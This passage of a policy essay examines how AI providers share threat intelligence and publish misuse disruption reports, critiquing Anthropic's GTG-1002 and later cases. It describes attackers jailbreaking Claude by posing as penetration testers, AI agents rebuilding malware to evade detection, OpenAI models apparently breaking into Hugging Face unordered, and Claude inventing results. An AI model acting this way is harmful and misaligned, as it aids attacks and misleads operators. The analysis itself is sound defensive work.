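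The business groups say that fast sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. However, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, said in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) that there had not been "too much change" without a long-term extension. He added that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or expanding their efforts. AI providers are fairly new to this work, so the uncertainty may affect them more than the experienced companies in Daniel's alliance.

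It is also unclear how much of an AI provider's threat intelligence the Act covers. It clearly covers a server address used in an attack. It arguably covers a jailbreak, as a method of defeating a security control, but probably not a warning about what a company's own unreleased model can do. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to update them. A short renewal now seems the right first step, since it would keep the protection in place while lawmakers work on the definitions.

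### New channels for AI

In its July 2025 action plan, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for creating it, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington national security institute.

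The US government moved faster on software flaws, launching the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July, the month after President Trump ordered it. Gold Eagle brings together AI developers, including makers of open models, and operators of essential services to share information about flaws and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Officials didn't say which agency would run it from day to day or how they would protect its data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

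Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws, so it doesn't replace a channel for information about attackers. Anthropic has separately promised to give federal officials its threat-intelligence reports before publication. That helps the government, but a hospital needs the information before a report is finished.

*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The administration's public accounts of the task force have not mentioned CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without that agency. Their worry is reasonable because CISA has spent years building relationships with those operators.

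Companies and researchers have proposed further bodies. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The alliance had more than 120 members by then (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026), so it could reach many companies that the Forum doesn't. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that would combine intelligence from different sources. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes another report, which called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency.

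Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He pointed to companies' voluntary links with the government, the Forum's agreement and the sector centres. Meserole has an interest in the Forum's own channel, but his argument is persuasive for warning victims, since Health-ISAC already reaches hospitals. It is weaker for exchanges between AI companies, because the Forum has only six members. An AI centre would be worth creating if it connected the remaining providers, cloud hosts and model resellers to the existing sector centres.

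The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence"), President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement said "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the two governments were still developing it in mid-November (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

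Such a channel is unlikely to help with ordinary crime, because neither government will want to give the other details of its companies' weaknesses, but it could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone ordering them to. If they had entered a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government might have suspected a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation with evidence could have done a great deal to ease that suspicion. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular tests of the channel would be a good start, since officials are more likely to trust a message from someone they already know.

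### Antitrust law and commercial rivalry

Antitrust law restricts exchanges between competitors that could help them coordinate prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. FDD says the statement left an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices, and that this exception has made AI companies cautious.

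The antitrust risk depends on what companies share. A malicious server's address reveals nothing about prices, but a detailed account of how a suspicious customer used a model might reveal that customer's volume and spending. The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't cover boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, so companies should be especially careful with account traces and bans. If the Act lapses, sharing indicators will remain legal in most cases, but companies will have to rely on general law and the 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

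Providers can avoid most of the problem by sharing evidence and letting each company make its own decision. An agreement to ban the same people would create more legal risk and make mistakes worse. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026. If every rival had copied those bans, an innocent penetration tester could have lost access to every provider and had to appeal to each one separately. A provider that shares evidence about an account should therefore send a correction when it reverses the ban.

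Rivalry between companies is a harder obstacle to sharing than antitrust law. A company that investigates an attacker pays for the investigation while its competitors share the benefit, and reporting a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its own product. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June ended with the government forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. That gives every provider a reason to hesitate before telling others about a serious bypass.

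Companies do cooperate when they could all lose money. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation threatens their business directly, but it also matters for security. As Meserole notes, it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can then misuse the copy if its maker publishes the weights. Providers have less commercial reason to report the theft of a clinic's records. The Forum could require a minimum contribution from each member, or customers and regulators could ask providers how many victims' cases they have passed on.

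### Keeping shared information from attackers

A shared collection of jailbreaks would be valuable to any criminal who stole it. A provider that finds a jailbreak can reduce this danger by sending other companies a way to detect it and giving the full prompt only to the staff who need to reproduce it. The provider should warn companies whose models have the same weakness before it publishes anything, even if its own fix is ready.

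Security teams commonly label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The labels depend on trust, and a dishonest insider can ignore them, so information that would be very damaging in the wrong hands is safer with a small group. Attackers' server addresses are usually better shared widely. An attacker may notice and change servers, but wider sharing protects more organisations, and the address would soon have been useless anyway.

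Meserole also asked for guidance on export controls and on when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. Both questions matter to a provider deciding whether to send a jailbreak to a foreign colleague or a government office. The 2015 Act exempts indicators shared under it from public-records requests, which is another reason to keep the Act in force.

### Customer privacy and warrants

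Most useful reports don't need to include a customer's conversations. Before companies share an indicator, the 2015 Act requires them to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to a threat. A provider should go further and leave out the identity of anyone whose account a thief has used.

Comparing accounts across companies is harder. Two providers might compare hashes of their customers' email addresses, which are scrambled values that are the same whenever the address is the same. But somebody with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for matches, so hashing protects the addresses less than it appears to. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. It would suit lists of payment details linked to serious misuse, if a person still reviews each match.

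Sharing with governments raises a more serious concern. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the American government but generally doesn't stop a private company from volunteering what it found in its own monitoring. The Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can give the government the contents of messages, except in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, but it is unclear how far the law covers conversations with an AI model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share threat indicators even when other laws would forbid it. Government agencies can use those indicators to investigate some crimes besides hacking, including identity fraud and theft of trade secrets.

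A channel for warning about attacks could give police information they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The danger grows if officials tell the provider whom to look for. Courts can treat a company that searches at the government's direction as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies.

A provider can warn agencies quickly without giving them open access to its customers' data. It can send server addresses, methods and the names of organisations at risk at once, and require a court order for conversations and account holders' identities unless someone's life or safety is in danger. It should refuse informal requests to monitor a named user. It should also publish how often it volunteers customers' content to governments, counted separately from court-ordered disclosures, so that customers can see whether officials are using voluntary disclosure to avoid warrants.

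## Publishing reports on disrupted misuse

A published disruption report can reach people outside private sharing channels, such as officials in a town that belongs to no sharing centre or a legislator drafting a reporting law. Providers have published such reports since early 2024, and their quality varies a lot.

### What a report should contain

Readers want different things from a report. A network defender needs indicators of compromise to look for in old logs. A legislator needs to know how much harm the model added, so the provider has to separate what the model did from what the attackers could already do with ordinary tools. Other providers learn most from how the provider discovered the misuse. If it learned of the attack from an outside tip, its own detection had missed it, and a rival with similar detection may be missing similar attacks.

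Every reader of a misuse report needs to know whom the attack harmed, what the provider did about it, and when. The report should count attempts separately from successes. A provider that names a culprit should state its confidence and its grounds. "High confidence" describes how sure the analysts are, and readers can't test that judgment without seeing some of the evidence.

### The first two years

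The practice dates from 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports on five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company's analysts saw the activity on infrastructure they had already linked to the groups and told OpenAI, which closed the accounts. Readers therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's logs alone.

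The groups had used the models for ordinary office tasks, such as translating papers, fixing code, looking up public information and drafting emails, though some of the emails were for phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools provided. Microsoft also proposed nine categories of AI-assisted technique so that companies could describe cases in the same terms. Both companies promised to keep the public informed, but Microsoft added "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when warranted", so each could decide what to disclose.

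Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) extended the practice to campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed seven reports from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's report, published in January 2025, covered attempts by scammers and state-aligned groups to misuse its Gemini models.

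Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated ransom notes and gave technical indicators only to "key partners".

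OpenAI's cases from the same period were less dramatic. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) said the attackers in OpenAI's October 2025 report were mostly adding AI to tools they already had. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, a case that no single provider's report can cover fully.

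OpenAI's reports of June, August and October 2026 all dealt with influence operations. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, has separate headings for the actor and the impact of each campaign, which makes cases easy to compare. One campaign involved a Russian-run research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

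### GTG-1002 and the argument over autonomy

The most disputed report so far is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

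The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests, much as an honest penetration tester would have described the work. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but Anthropic detected it because of the sustained activity.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but didn't define the unit of work it was counting, and the percentage depends heavily on the unit. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the human share of that job was between 1% and 14%.

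The human role was much larger when measured by important decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what data to keep. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The 80% to 90% figure also leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part and said people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. His estimate is more useful than the percentage because a defender can picture one attacker doing the work of ten.

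The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The true figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person, so it supports the argument for autonomy, but the original number made the argument look far stronger. Anthropic marked the correction on the page.

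The full report also contains evidence that Claude was not fully autonomous. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### What the critics wanted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it has sharing agreements with, but hadn't wanted to make them public.

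Beaumont was right that this left most defenders with nothing to use. If Anthropic had published the group's old server addresses, a company that Anthropic hadn't shared them with could have searched its September logs for them. Publishing them would probably have revealed little to the group, which already knew that Anthropic had banned its accounts, and about two months had passed since detection. There may have been a good reason to withhold some of the addresses, such as a police request, but Anthropic didn't give one.

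Beaumont's other point is less damaging. If the tools were familiar, defenders had less need for new indicators and mainly needed to learn that a small team could now run many such attacks at once. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know how often the model had failed and how often people had stepped in. Those figures would have helped readers judge the claim about the model's autonomy.

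TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic could have answered him by publishing how often Claude refused the attackers. Others went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). That seems very unlikely, because Anthropic said it had notified authorities and affected organisations, and inventing the case would have meant trusting all of them to keep quiet.

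The report attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained its method and that no government had publicly confirmed the finding. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and it chose targets that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group also worked office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

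The overlap with earlier groups is good evidence if it is as close as Klein suggests. The office hours are weak evidence, since a private contractor in China would keep them too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model and suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that they wanted a good model. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had already caught two Chinese state-linked groups using OpenAI's models.

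### Two cases from September 2026

Anthropic's next threat report came out on 10 September 2026. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations and weapons software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This time Anthropic published indicators for several of the hacking cases.

One of them is GTG-20006, an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state hacking group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 identity records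 from a North African government authority.

The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People still made each targeting decision. Defenders used to create extra work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic argues that AI can now shift that burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

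The published indicators are less valuable than they look, because a signature for a malicious file will soon be out of date if the group can rebuild the file automatically. Anthropic's description of the group's habits, such as adding its own devices to victims' accounts, will probably stay useful for longer.

The second case, GTG-10007, has no list of indicators. Anthropic describes a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. They took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also ran Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. In a separate effort, the team used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security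 product.

Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates and didn't say how many others there were. The Next Web attributes the whole operation to two students. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also opens by attributing it to two students, and says only later that students did part of the work. Two students acting alone would be much stronger evidence of uplift than two students on a larger team, so Anthropic should have given the team's size or said that it didn't know.

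Anthropic doesn't say whether it told the makers of the security product and the network equipment about the flaws. It was right not to name the products publicly, but the makers needed to know at once because Anthropic had seen attackers find working zero-days. Anthropic also published the students' field of study, along with one student's past employer and a company where that student was applying for a job. These details don't help defenders, and classmates could probably use them to identify the student, who has had no trial and no chance to reply.

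### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies show what is possible, and Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse". For a broader picture, Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose records were detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

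Most of the account holders used AI to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others inside a network.

On the study's 0-to-100 risk score, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

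Some of that difference arises because the score counts the model's contribution and the impact, so a person who uses Claude inside a victim's network will tend to score higher than one who only writes code. To check whether technical skill was driving the results, the researchers removed it from the score, and the ranking barely changed. A similar test that left out the techniques would show whether lateral movement predicts danger or only adds to the score.

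The GTG-1002 case shows why counting techniques isn't enough to assess risk. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it linked those techniques into a largely automatic operation, which ATT&CK has no category for yet.

### Why caught attackers can't measure total misuse

The study covers people whom Anthropic caught, banned and could describe in detail. It leaves out attackers who avoided detection, those who used another company's model, and those who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Open-weight models were one of attackers' main sources of AI this autumn, so the study may miss many people.

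Selection can distort trends as well as totals. In the invented example below, the number of attackers and their mix of risk levels stay the same all year, but the provider gets better at catching the riskier ones.

| | Attackers in each half-year | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Medium risk or higher | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
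| Medium or higher, as a share of those caught | | 33% | 56% |

Better detection alone can therefore produce the entire rise Anthropic observed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of theirs. Some of the increase is probably real, since agents improved a lot that year and more users asked for help inside networks. But the figures don't show how much, and they don't support the study's broader claim that more people are using AI for attacks.

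The requirement for detailed records could add another bias. An agent that works for hours produces a long record, while someone who asks three questions leaves almost nothing to match against a catalogue. As more attackers switch to agents, more of them will qualify for the sample even if their aims haven't changed. Four-fifths of the people in the study had misused Claude Code.

The 6.5% figure also needs careful interpretation. It may mean that few attackers use AI inside networks, or that those who do are better at hiding it. An attacker skilled enough to move through a company's systems undetected may also know how to use a model without attracting attention.

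A provider could do better by running the same detection rules over both periods, or by having reviewers check a random sample of traffic under strict privacy rules. It could also compare two independent ways of finding attackers. Suppose classifiers catch 400 attackers, outside tips identify 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The classifiers caught 20 of the 50 attackers identified by tips, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all attackers, there were about 1,000 in total. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if the same people tend to escape both kinds of detection, which is likely here, but even a rough minimum would be more informative than a count of bans.

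### Objections to publishing

A disruption report is also advertising, because it shows off a powerful model and a capable security team. The GTG-1002 report ends by encouraging companies to use AI for defence. The choice of subject can serve the publisher too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, both probably run from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and seemed to be connected to a network that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting people who oppose them.

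OpenAI handled part of this conflict well. It said that most of the posts had drawn little or no engagement, rated the activity's impact at the lowest of six levels, and acknowledged that public concern about energy prices was genuine. However, it also called the targeting of data centres and OpenAI "significant" and described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. A hurried reader could conclude that people who object to a data centre are helping China. When a report concerns the provider's own business interests, an outside group should review it before publication.

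Self-interest doesn't make a report false, and these reports also contain admissions that make the provider look bad. Anthropic, for example, has publicly reported that attackers used its own product to break into government agencies. Providers would make fewer such admissions if they expected only ridicule in response.

Providers also differ in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta published regular reports on threats to its social networks but none on its frontier AI models, and the institute listed no such reports from xAI or DeepSeek. A company that publishes nothing can look safer than one that investigates thoroughly and reports what it finds, so customers and journalists should treat a long list of cases partly as a sign of effort. Governments could remove this advantage by requiring every large provider to publish a few basic figures each year, such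 as how many hacking investigations it opened and how many victims it warned.

Attackers may also learn from these reports. In November 2025 Anthropic described in general terms how GTG-1002 had organised its agents, and by the following September it was seeing the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. There is no evidence that the November report caused this, and attackers probably learned little from it, because free attack frameworks offer much the same design. But the September report describes attackers' workflows at greater length than most defenders need. A provider should publish what helps people recognise an attack and withhold what would help them build one. Anthropic did this in the September report's biology cases by withholding the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

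The hardest objection to answer about these reports is that nobody outside the company can check the logs behind them. A victim can confirm a break-in but usually can't tell whether an AI model was involved. Providers can't publish the logs, because they contain stolen data and customers' conversations. They could let a national response team or an independent researcher examine a case in confidence, then publish what that reviewer confirmed. Microsoft's part in the 2024 report shows that two organisations can examine the same attackers using different evidence.

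### A checklist, applied to GTG-20006

The questions below would help a reader judge any disruption report. The answers are for Anthropic's account of GTG-20006.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the provider find the misuse? | Anthropic doesn't explain. |
| Does it separate attempts from successes? | Partly. It describes several thefts but gives no total number of break-ins. |
| What did the model add? | It describes the tasks in detail, but not how often Claude refused or failed. |
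| What did the provider do, and when? | It disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence "where appropriate". It gives no dates. |
| Did it warn the victims? | It doesn't say. |
| Can defenders use the report? | Yes. It names the malware and lists indicators. |
| How sure is the attribution, and why? | It cites language, methods, targets and other public reporting, but states no level of confidence. |
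| Can outsiders check any of it? | Partly. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July. |

The account is far more useful to a defender than the GTG-1002 report was, and Microsoft's earlier research makes its central claims easier to believe. Its worst omission is whether Anthropic warned the victims, which matters a great deal to a drone maker whose designs are in Russian hands. In its account of the ShinyHunters extortion cases, Anthropic does say that it contacted victims. Here it may have left the warnings to governments, or it may have warned the victims itself and not thought to mention it.

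Anthropic could fill several of these gaps by including a short timeline of each case that shows when the misuse began, when the company noticed it, when it cut off access and when it warned the victims. If the police ask the company to withhold a date, the report can say so. A timeline would also show how long the attackers operated before anyone stopped them, the figure a provider has most reason to leave out.
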